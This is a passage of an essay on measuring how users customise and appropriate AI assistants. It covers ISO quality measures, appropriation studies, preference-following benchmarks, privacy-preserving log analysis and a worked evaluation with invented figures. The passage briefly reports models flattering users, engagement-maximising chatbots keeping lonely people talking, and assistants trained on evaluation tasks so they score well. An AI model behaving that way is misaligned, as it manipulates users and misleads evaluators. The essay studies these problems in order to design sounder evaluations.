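The 2023 edition also adds "user engagement", the capability to present functions and information in a way that encourages continued interaction. The note to this definition mentions harmless examples, such as harmonious colours and friendly voice guidance. The measure is a problem for products like ChatGPT, because a chatbot that encouraged a lonely person to keep talking all evening could also score well. An evaluator of a companion product would therefore need to measure harm too.

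### Measures of customisation

The 2026 draft also has three measures of customisation, each a ratio *A*/*B*:

| Measure | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Functional customisability | Functions and procedures that users can customise | Functions and procedures that users could benefit from customising |
| Interface customisability | Interface elements that users can customise | All interface elements |
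| Installation customisability | Cases where a user succeeds in customising the installation | Cases where a user tries |

Interface customisability and functional customisability measure what users can change, whether or not they change it. A word processor that let users rearrange every menu would score well on interface customisability, even though only 4% of the WordPerfect users in Page and colleagues' study had changed their menus. Functional customisability is better because it counts only the functions worth customising, but someone still has to decide which functions those are.

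Both measures suit programs with a fixed set of buttons and functions. They make less sense for an AI assistant, whose users can ask for almost any change through the same text box. Its interface might have only a dozen elements, and nobody could list all the procedures people might want to customise.

Installation customisability covers a minor task, but its form is the most useful of the three because it measures whether people got the result they wanted. An evaluator could adapt it to standing instructions. If 30 people each gave an assistant a standing instruction and it worked as intended for 21 of them, the score would be 0.7. The measure would still miss people who never tried, such as the Athena staff who had no time, so the evaluator should also report how many people tried.

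In the draft, ISO/IEC give the first two measures the lowest level of recommendation because their reliability is unknown. They advise evaluators to use measures at this level only as a reference when developing new ones.

The draft also defines "usage similarity", a ratio for cases where one product replaces another. It is the share of the old product's functions that people can perform in the new one without additional learning or a workaround. For people who have customised a product, an evaluator could calculate the same ratio for their own routines. If a GPT-4o user had ten established ways of working and seven carried over to its replacement, the score would be 0.7. Such scores would have given OpenAI some warning of the protests, although they would not have measured how much people minded losing the routines that didn't carry over.

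ISO 9241-110, a standard on how people interact with software, treats customisation as part of good design. Its 2006 edition had "suitability for individualisation" as one of seven principles, and the 2026 draft of 25023 still lists it. The 2020 edition of 9241-110 covers individualisation under controllability instead. This seems reasonable, since customisation is one way of controlling a product, but evaluators who check only the main principles may now overlook customisation.

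ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, is a separate quality model for AI systems. It adds "functional adaptability", which concerns how well a system learns from data or from the results of its earlier actions, and "user controllability", which concerns whether users can intervene in time. Functional adaptability is close to personalisation. User controllability is more like being able to stop a system than being able to give it standing instructions, because the user's intervention need not have a lasting effect. A system could therefore do well on both without letting users customise it.

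### Is faithful use better?

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask people how they use a product. The usability researcher Bevan notes that software developers sometimes measure satisfaction with ad hoc questionnaires, but that questionnaires give more reliable results when they are designed with psychometric methods, which psychologists use to build and check tests. The main difficulty in measuring appropriation with a questionnaire is deciding what a high score should mean.

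Dix and other researchers in human-computer interaction use "appropriation" for unexpected uses. *Learning about Appropriation from Information Systems Research* (Salovaara, 2011) points out that researchers who study companies' computer systems often use it for practices that are "faithful" to managers' intentions, and tend to call unexpected uses "reinvention" or "creative use". A high level of appropriation could therefore mean that people use a system in unexpected ways in one study, and that they use it as managers intended in another.

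The idea of faithfulness comes from adaptive structuration theory, which DeSanctis and Poole proposed in 1994 to explain how technology, work groups and organisations shape one another. They called appropriation faithful if it is in the spirit of the technology's design, and unfaithful otherwise. In 1997 Chin, Gopal and Salisbury developed a questionnaire to measure faithfulness in groups using electronic meeting systems, software that helps people discuss ideas and vote on them. Group members rate statements about whether they used the system properly and whether its developers would approve of how they used it. Chin and colleagues tested the questionnaire statistically in a series of experiments.

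The scale treats fidelity as good, whereas Dix counts departures from the designers' plans as a sign of success. These views can be compatible, because an unplanned use can still be in the spirit of the design. The onCue user who typed a name into a blank document was using onCue for its purpose of finding information about a piece of text, but the people who used two rings on a payphone to avoid paying for a call were not acting in the spirit of the phone company's design. A measure of fidelity could therefore distinguish between unforeseen uses that a count would treat alike. It is also valuable for safety-critical systems.

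The scale would measure what people believe about the designers' intentions, however, not whether a use was any good. Someone who files a tax return with Claude Code may suspect that its developers intended it for other uses, and so score low on fidelity even if the return is correct. The instructor might score high, because an assistant that accepts any request gives no sign that judging essays is improper. The makers of AI assistants also often keep part of their intentions in a confidential system prompt.

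It is also unclear whose intentions should count. Managers might buy an assistant to reduce the time staff spend on reports, while its designers want people to think more carefully about what they write. An employee who used it to check every argument twice would be faithful to the designers' intentions but not the managers'. A questionnaire for AI tools should tell respondents whose intentions to consider.

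### The digital camera survey

A survey can also ask which unplanned uses people know and have tried. Salovaara, Helfenstein and colleagues, in *What Explains Differences in Users’ Inclination to Appropriate Technology for Unconventional Purposes?*, did this for digital cameras, including those in phones. Between November 2008 and January 2009 they collected 2,388 complete answers in Finland. They chose eight unconventional uses:

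| Use | What people did with the camera |
|---|---|
| Mirror | Pointed it at themselves to see how they looked |
| Map | Photographed a map and used the photo in its place |
| Notes | Recorded visual information, such as clothes in a shop |
| Scanner | Stored printed pages as pictures |
| Memory card | Plugged it into a computer to carry files |
| Lamp | Used it as a source of light |
| Instructions | Took a series of photos to explain the steps of a task |
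| Periscope | Looked into places they could not otherwise see |

For each use, people answered on a six-point scale, from never having thought of it to having made it an established habit. The researchers calculated two scores from 0 to 8, one for how many uses a person knew about and one for how many they had tried. For example, a person might regularly use a camera as a mirror and a scanner, have used it once as a lamp, and know that it could replace a map without having tried this. If they had never thought of the other four uses, they would score 4 for knowledge and 3 for use. The distinction matters because, on average, 21% of answers were that the person knew about a use but had never tried it.

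The researchers define appropriation as inventing a purpose previously unknown to the user, but neither score measures invention. Someone who had learned all eight uses from a friend could score 8 on both. The researchers therefore also asked people how they had learned each use. On average, 54% of those who knew a use could remember at least partly how they had learned it. Among them, 39% had invented it alone and 21% had learned it from others. These figures depend on how accurately people remembered, and the other 46% could not remember at all.

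Salovaara and colleagues studied about 700 self-described snapshot takers to find out who appropriates cameras. They left out keener photographers, who might have discovered more uses simply by taking more pictures. The strongest predictors were knowledge of the technology, such as understanding a camera's functions and how to edit photos, and exchanging ideas with other people. Knowledge by itself accounted for 18% of the variation in how many uses people knew, and exchanging ideas accounted for 11%. A model that also included gender, age and how often people used a phone camera accounted for 24%.

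This offers some support for Dix's claim that people who improvise with a tool understand it. But most of the variation remained unexplained, and people may also come to understand a camera by trying new things with it. Curiosity and a desire to learn did not significantly improve the predictions, and the researchers left the explanation for future work.

The finding about exchanging ideas is less certain. Salovaara's 2011 paper reported that further analysis again linked appropriation to technological understanding and frequent use, but not to a social style of use. People seemed to divide into those who discovered uses alone and those who learned them from others. Salovaara concluded that sharing scripts, one of the usual ways to spread new uses, mainly helps technically skilled people, who would find many of the uses anyway. Sharing scripts also doesn't help spread uses that leave the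 technology unchanged, such as photographing a document.

The choice of uses affects the results. Men generally knew more of the eight uses than women did, but not the mirror or the lamp, so a list with more uses like those two might have reduced or reversed the difference. Some cameras could not serve as memory cards, which gave their owners less chance of a high score. The list is also dated. Phones now come with a torch and a document scanner, so people who use them for these purposes are doing what the designers intended.

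A list of unusual uses for an AI assistant would probably become outdated much faster. In two pilot studies, the camera researchers asked people to describe their own uses instead, but the answers were either unclear or already covered by their list. An AI version could use an updated list and ask people for a specific recent example of each use and how they knew the result was right. That last question was less necessary in the camera survey, because anyone can see whether a photo of a map is readable.

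### The Creativity Support Index

Cherry and Latulipe's Creativity Support Index measures how well a tool supports creative work. After a creative task, people rate the tool on six factors: exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. They then choose the more important factor in each of the 15 possible pairs, and a factor's weight is the number of times it is chosen, from 0 to 5. Each factor has a score from 0 to 20, and the index is the weighted sum of these scores divided by 3, which gives a maximum of 100.

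The weights help when people use the same tool for different purposes. Suppose two people each rate an AI image generator 18 for exploration and 6 for collaboration. One works alone and gives exploration a weight of 5 and collaboration 0, so these ratings contribute 30 points to the index. The other works in a team and reverses the weights, so the same ratings contribute only 10. In an unweighted average, they would contribute equally for both people.

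The exploration factor is relevant to appropriation because people who can easily try different ideas may be more likely to find new uses for a tool. But the index measures support for creativity in the task people have just done, so a tool can score highly even when everyone uses it exactly as its designers intended. It also relies on users' opinions of their results, which are better evidence about a poster or a song than about a tax return.

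## How to measure customisation and appropriation in an AI tool

Each existing measure covers only part of the problem, so an evaluator has to combine several. Suppose a company sells an AI writing assistant to offices, and 1,000 people try it in its first three months. The assistant and the figures are invented, but researchers and AI companies have already used most of the methods.

### Listing the intended uses before release

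Before release, the company writes a dated list of intended uses and gives a copy to someone outside the product team. The list has two entries, drafting work emails and editing reports. Each entry needs to state what it includes and excludes. For example, drafting work emails includes replies and reminders but not a letter to the user's landlord. Two people then apply the list separately to fifty sample requests, and the company rewrites any entry they disagree about.

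If the company later adds a button for a use that customers discovered, it puts that use on a second list but also keeps counting against the original list. Otherwise the number of unforeseen uses would fall whenever the company learned from its users, as it would have with onCue.

Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend a similar precaution in SCU-GenEval, their framework for evaluating AI by its effects on people. Before a product goes into use, evaluators register which outcomes they will measure, when, for which groups and against what comparison. This stops them from later choosing whichever measure makes the product look best.

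### Counting customisation

The company measures customisation in four ways:

| Measure | Result | How the company calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 40% | 400 of 1,000 users changed something |
| Depth | 6% | 60 of 1,000 users wrote an instruction of their own |
| Persistence | 60% | 900 of 1,500 changes were still in place after 30 days |
| Sharing | 20% | 12 of the 60 people who wrote instructions passed one on |

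Of the other 340 people who changed something, 240 only chose from a menu and 100 copied a colleague's instruction. All 100 copied from the same 12 people, this product's local experts. An update that broke those 12 people's instructions could therefore affect 112 people.

These figures do not show why people made the changes. The company therefore picks 200 changes at random and asks each user, straight afterwards, what prompted the change. Two people sort the answers, using reasons like those Mackay found at Project Athena:

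| Reason for the change | Changes | Kept after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, such as restoring old behaviour or stopping an annoyance | 80 | 70 (88%) |
| Anything else, such as speeding up a frequent task | 120 | 50 (42%) |

Persistence in this sample is again 60%. People kept most of their repairs and dropped most of their other changes, so the customisations that lasted are mainly evidence of what the company got wrong rather than of users' enthusiasm.

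### Testing whether customisations work

People may keep an instruction without realising that the assistant ignores it, as AI models often used to do. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, wrote 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question to which a generic answer would probably go against that preference. In one example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns of conversation, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. On questions about restaurants, OpenAI's o1-preview followed it 50% of the time, and 98% when the researchers added a reminder to consider the user's preferences, so it had evidently kept the information but often failed to use it.

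Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, on 100 simulated users. The models did worse when conversations were longer, when users only hinted at what they liked, and when a preference had to carry over to a new subject. For instance, someone who buys eco-friendly cosmetics for ethical reasons may want eco-friendly cleaning products too. The difficulty with new subjects matters for appropriation because people who find an unforeseen use for an assistant are likely to take their preferences into an area they have never discussed with it.

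Models can also follow a preference where it does not belong. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave models the saved preferences of ten simulated users, based on the kinds of setting that ChatGPT offers. The models then wrote formal messages, such as a letter asking a court clerk for more time. Bold type might suit such a letter, but jokes would not. The researchers measured how often each model applied preferences that suited the message and how often it applied ones that did not. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to use only suitable preferences:

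| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |

These four models would have scored about equally on a test that only checked whether they followed preferences. The added instruction helped a lot, but it reduced the use of suitable preferences by less than four percentage points. The models are about a year old, so the exact rates may no longer apply, but evaluators still need both measures.

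People seem better than models at judging when a preference is relevant. In one setting of *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, compared with 6% to 38% for the models. More capable models did worse. Better memory does not reliably solve the problem either. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested for four kinds of excess: mentioning an interest too often, using personal information in socially inappropriate ways, bringing it up when it was irrelevant, and flattering the user. Adding a memory system affected models differently, sometimes in opposite directions.

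Most of these tests rely on simulated users and on researchers' views of what is appropriate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked users to judge responses that drew on their memories in different ways. Similarly, the company can, with users' permission, test 50 of their instructions, each on ten requests where the user wants the instruction to apply and ten where they do not. It should publish how often the assistant follows the instructions in each set, for example 90% in the first and 30% in the second.

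### Measuring unforeseen use and breadth

The company next sorts the assistant's sessions by use:

| Use | On the original list? | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting work emails | Yes | 70% |
| Editing reports | Yes | 10% |
| Turning meeting notes into task lists | No | 10% |
| Checking contracts for missing clauses | No | 10% |

The share of unforeseen use is 20%. Breadth, which measures how evenly sessions are spread across uses, takes a little more calculation. It starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict the use of a session picked at random. If *p* is each use's share of sessions and ln is the natural logarithm, entropy is

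*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

and breadth is *e* to the power *H*. For the assistant,

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94, so breadth = *e*^0.94 ≈ 2.6.

If each of the four uses had a 25% share, *H* would be ln 4, or about 1.39, and breadth would be exactly 4. Breadth is therefore an effective number of uses. The assistant's sessions are only as varied as if they were split equally among 2.6 uses.

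Breadth depends on how the company defines its categories. If it split emails into messages to colleagues and messages to customers, at 35% each, breadth would rise from 2.6 to 4.2 even though nobody had done anything new. The company therefore needs to settle on one set of categories before comparing two months or two products.

Breadth can also rise because a product has lost users. If half of the email sessions moved to a rival product, the assistant's breadth would rise to 3.3. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that the ten most common tasks in its Claude chat product had fallen from 24% to 19% of conversations within three months. This was partly because coding had moved to other Anthropic products and partly because new, more casual users had joined. Almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples, so usage had become more varied without many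 new uses.

A total for the whole product also hides differences between people. If a quarter of the users only wrote emails, another quarter only checked contracts, and so on, breadth would be 4, but each person's breadth would be only 1. The company should also calculate breadth for individuals if it wants to know whether people find new uses for a tool they already have.

### Sorting usage logs without reading them

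To fill in the table of uses, the company has to sort thousands of sessions, but its staff should not read customers' emails and contracts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses AI to sort conversations instead. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers, and another model writes a title and summary for each group. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any summary that still reveals private information. Researchers see only the remaining groups. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

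Clio does not need a list of uses in advance, so it can reveal unexpected ones. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it assigned 94% to the right broad category, though real conversations are probably messier.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 let three outside research groups use it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns them about several errors:

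- About 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group, in a check that covered only topics.
- About 10% of conversations cover several topics, but each goes into only one group.
- If a question assumes that every conversation contains a problem, the model will find one, however minor.
- Group sizes can change when the tool sorts the same data again.

These errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. According to Anthropic (2026), some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative chats.

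Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains. The writing-assistant company can combine the two by running an open-ended search each month, adding any new use to its fixed categories, and sorting all earlier sessions again. It should also interview users, because a use that only a few people have discovered will be in a group too small for the tool to show.

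Even a good classifier can greatly exaggerate rare uses. Suppose it labels 5% of intended sessions as unforeseen and 5% of unforeseen sessions as intended. If unforeseen use is really 20%, the classifier will report 23%, which is tolerable. If it is really 1%, the classifier will report 5.9%, and most of what it has found will be mistakes. The company can correct the total if it knows both error rates:

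true share = (measured share − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of intended sessions labelled unforeseen, and *b* is the share of unforeseen sessions labelled intended. To estimate them, people have to review a sample of sessions whose users have agreed to the review.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used artificial medical chats and a local copy of Clio to show that private information can leak despite several layers of privacy protection. Anthropic's outside auditors could not identify anyone from the summaries the company published in August 2026, but they assumed a less powerful attacker than *CLIOPATRA* did. *Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published results but also tends to hide rare uses.

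### Checking whether unforeseen uses go well

A large share of unforeseen use is a good sign only if the assistant does those jobs well. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) measured success by asking Claude to assess anonymised transcripts. This is cheap, but a model that cannot judge who wrote an essay may also fail to notice when another model's verdict on it is wrong. The company instead asks specialists to check a random sample of sessions for each use, with the users' permission.

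They find that 90% of intended tasks succeed and 63% of unforeseen ones do. The ratio is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70, so unforeseen tasks succeed 70% as often as intended ones. Unlike the flexibility measure based on the 2011 ISO standard, this ratio gives more weight to common uses than to rare ones.

The 63% averages two very different results. The assistant turned meeting notes into correct task lists 90% of the time, but its contract checks were right only 36% of the time. The company could therefore advertise the first use and warn people about the second. It should also publish the two success rates behind the ratio. If success on intended tasks fell from 90% to 70% and the 63% stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.90 even though the product had become worse.

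The company should report the number of serious failures as well as the success rate. If 3 of 200 contract checks led someone to sign a contract without a clause they needed, hundreds of well-edited reports would not make up for those failures. The company should also include harm to people who do not use the assistant. Some harm will not show up in a single session, as when people gradually withdraw from their friends after making ChatGPT a companion.

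The company also tests what people can do without the assistant. They edit a report unaided before they first use it and again twelve weeks later, and so does a similar group without access to the assistant:

| Group | Score before | Score after 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Without it | 60 | 63 | +3 |

The assistant's estimated effect is −5 points, because its users also missed the improvement that came with practice. Some users may accept this loss, just as most people accept being worse at mental arithmetic because they have calculators. The loss matters more if they can no longer spot the assistant's mistakes.

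### Comparing customisable and fixed versions

People who customise a tool often do better with it, but they may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it compared newer Claude users with people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points on the same kinds of task, and 4 points after also adjusting for country, model and type of use. The longer-standing users may have learned to use Claude better, or early adopters may differ from people who sign up later.

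The company can avoid this problem with an experiment. It randomly gives some new users a version they can customise and others a fixed version, then sets everyone the same editing task. These are the results:

| Group | Share completing the task |
|---|---|
| Customisable version, people who customised (40%) | 80% |
| Customisable version, people who did not (60%) | 65% |
| Customisable version, everyone | 71% |
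| Fixed version, everyone | 69% |

Offering customisation raised completion by 2 points. This estimate compares everyone given the version with customisation to everyone given the version without it, which is fair because the versions were assigned at random. If the option made no difference to people who ignored it, customising helped the 40% who used it by 2 / 0.40 = 5 points on average. People who customised did 15 points better than those who were offered the option but didn't use it, but this gap isn't a fair measure of the effect because people chose whether to customise. The other 10 points would then reflect existing differences between the people who customise and those who don't.

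That calculation fails if the option also affects people who never use it. A confusing settings page could put them off, or they could benefit from a colleague's tips. Colleagues can also pass instructions to people with the fixed version, who could paste them into each request. The company should therefore randomise whole teams instead of individuals.

The experiment would need about 8,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need more if it randomised teams instead of individuals. With 1,000 users, the company could reliably detect only an effect of about 8 points or more.

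The company could test the value of a new use by showing a random half of its users that the assistant can turn meeting notes into task lists, then seeing whether they try it and whether their work improves. This would have to be a use that someone had already discovered, because the company can't randomly assign people to invent one. But many people come to appropriate a tool by learning uses from others.

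### How SCU-GenEval compares

Under SCU-GenEval, the company would start with people instead of the product. Evaluators identify everyone affected and what each group wants to achieve. They decide which abilities matter and how to measure them, predict how the AI might change those abilities, and then track the results over time. They also compare people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two together.

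Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate this with DevAssist, a hypothetical coding tool. Its vendor reports that it solves 89% of benchmark problems and helps engineers finish tickets 32% faster. In the full evaluation, its utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. If these groups made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the people affected, the average would be +0.10. A company that looked only at this average would introduce the tool, even though it made things worse for 40% of the people affected.

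The framework shows who gains and who loses better than the writing-assistant evaluation does. However, it can measure an unforeseen use only after somebody has noticed it, and it barely covers customisation.

Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that following people for months is expensive. They suggest using AI to simulate users and estimate long-term effects within days, after checking the simulations against real people. They also argue that a harmful product can cost far more than an evaluation. This argument is convincing for hospitals, but less so for a small company whose assistant writes reminders. Simulated users cannot replace real ones when researchers are looking for new uses, because the researchers decide what each simulated user wants.

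### What teachers look for in AI tools

Users may also have their own ideas about what an evaluation should measure. Demszky, Mah and Higgins (2026), in *Practitioner Voices Summit*, brought 61 American mathematics educators together for two days in 2025 and asked them to write criteria for judging AI tools. The researchers analysed 211 criteria from 55 teachers. These are some of the things the teachers looked for:

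| What the teachers wanted | Teachers who included it |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and transparency | 27 |
| Accuracy | 26 |
| Accessibility for different learners | 26 |
| Adaptability | 24 |
| Awareness of the classroom context | 23 |
| Saving time and effort | 20 |
| Making students do the hard thinking | 20 |
| Control for the teacher | 8 |
| Keeping the teacher's own voice and style | 1 |

Teachers cared about adaptability almost as much as accuracy, but few explicitly asked for control. They may have preferred a tool that offers several options to one they have to configure, or they may have taken control for granted. In either case, the number of settings they changed would be a poor measure of their satisfaction.

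The top criterion would improve the writing-assistant evaluation, because success rates alone do not show whether users could have seen a failure coming. One teacher wanted a tool that admits fairly often that it doesn't know something. The company could test this by asking the assistant to do jobs it is bad at, such as checking contracts, and recording how often it warns the user.

Only 3% of the criteria were for AI to act as a coach that would improve the teacher's own work. Most teachers wanted an assistant to carry out their plans, so they might not think to ask for a test of what they can do unaided. An evaluation based entirely on users' criteria could therefore miss a loss of skill. The group was also unusual, since its members had applied to attend a meeting about AI and 74% were not sceptical about it.

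### Can companies game these measures?

Once a company rewards its staff for raising a number, they may find ways to raise it that do not help users. This is known as Goodhart's law, and every measure in the evaluation is open to it:

| Measure | How to raise it without helping anyone | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Make everyone choose a colour when they sign up | Count only changes that people chose to make |
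| Persistence | Make settings hard to undo | Ask people whether they still want the change |
| Unforeseen use | Leave obvious uses off the original list | Have an outsider review the list before release |
| Breadth | Divide one category into several | Fix the categories in advance |
| Success ratio | Neglect the intended uses | Publish both success rates |

The precautions help, but they would not stop a determined company. The randomised experiment is harder to manipulate, especially if outsiders set the task and mark the results. Even then, the company could train its assistant on that kind of task, so the outsiders should change it from time to time.

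It would be safer not to set targets for reach or breadth. These numbers are most useful for deciding what to investigate. If the number of contract checks suddenly doubles, someone should find out why and whether the checks are any good, but nobody should be rewarded for the increase itself.

Breadth would also be an unfair target for tools that do one thing well. A grammar checker that people use only for grammar has a breadth of 1, the lowest possible, even if it never makes a mistake. Dix's espresso machine would get the same score. An evaluator should therefore use breadth only to describe a tool, and judge the grammar checker by how well it corrects grammar.

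### Counting people who left

Recent usage logs leave out people who have stopped using a product. Suppose 400 of the assistant's 1,000 users succeed at half of their tasks and leave within a month, while the other 600 stay and succeed at 85%. The log for the third month will show a success rate of 85%, but the average for everyone who tried the assistant is 71%. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its comparison of newer and longer-standing users, where it could not observe people who had signed up a year earlier and since left.

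Surveys can have the same gap. For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude, but excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. This made the usage figures less noisy but also removed many of the people most likely to have found Claude unhelpful.

People who abandon the assistant seldom undo their settings, so a simple count would treat those settings as kept, which can make customisation look more durable than it is. The company should calculate persistence only for active users and report separately how many people have left.

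Evaluators should also ask a sample of former users why they stopped using the tool. Some, like the programmer who used the Information Lens to clear out his mailing lists, stop because the tool has solved their problem.
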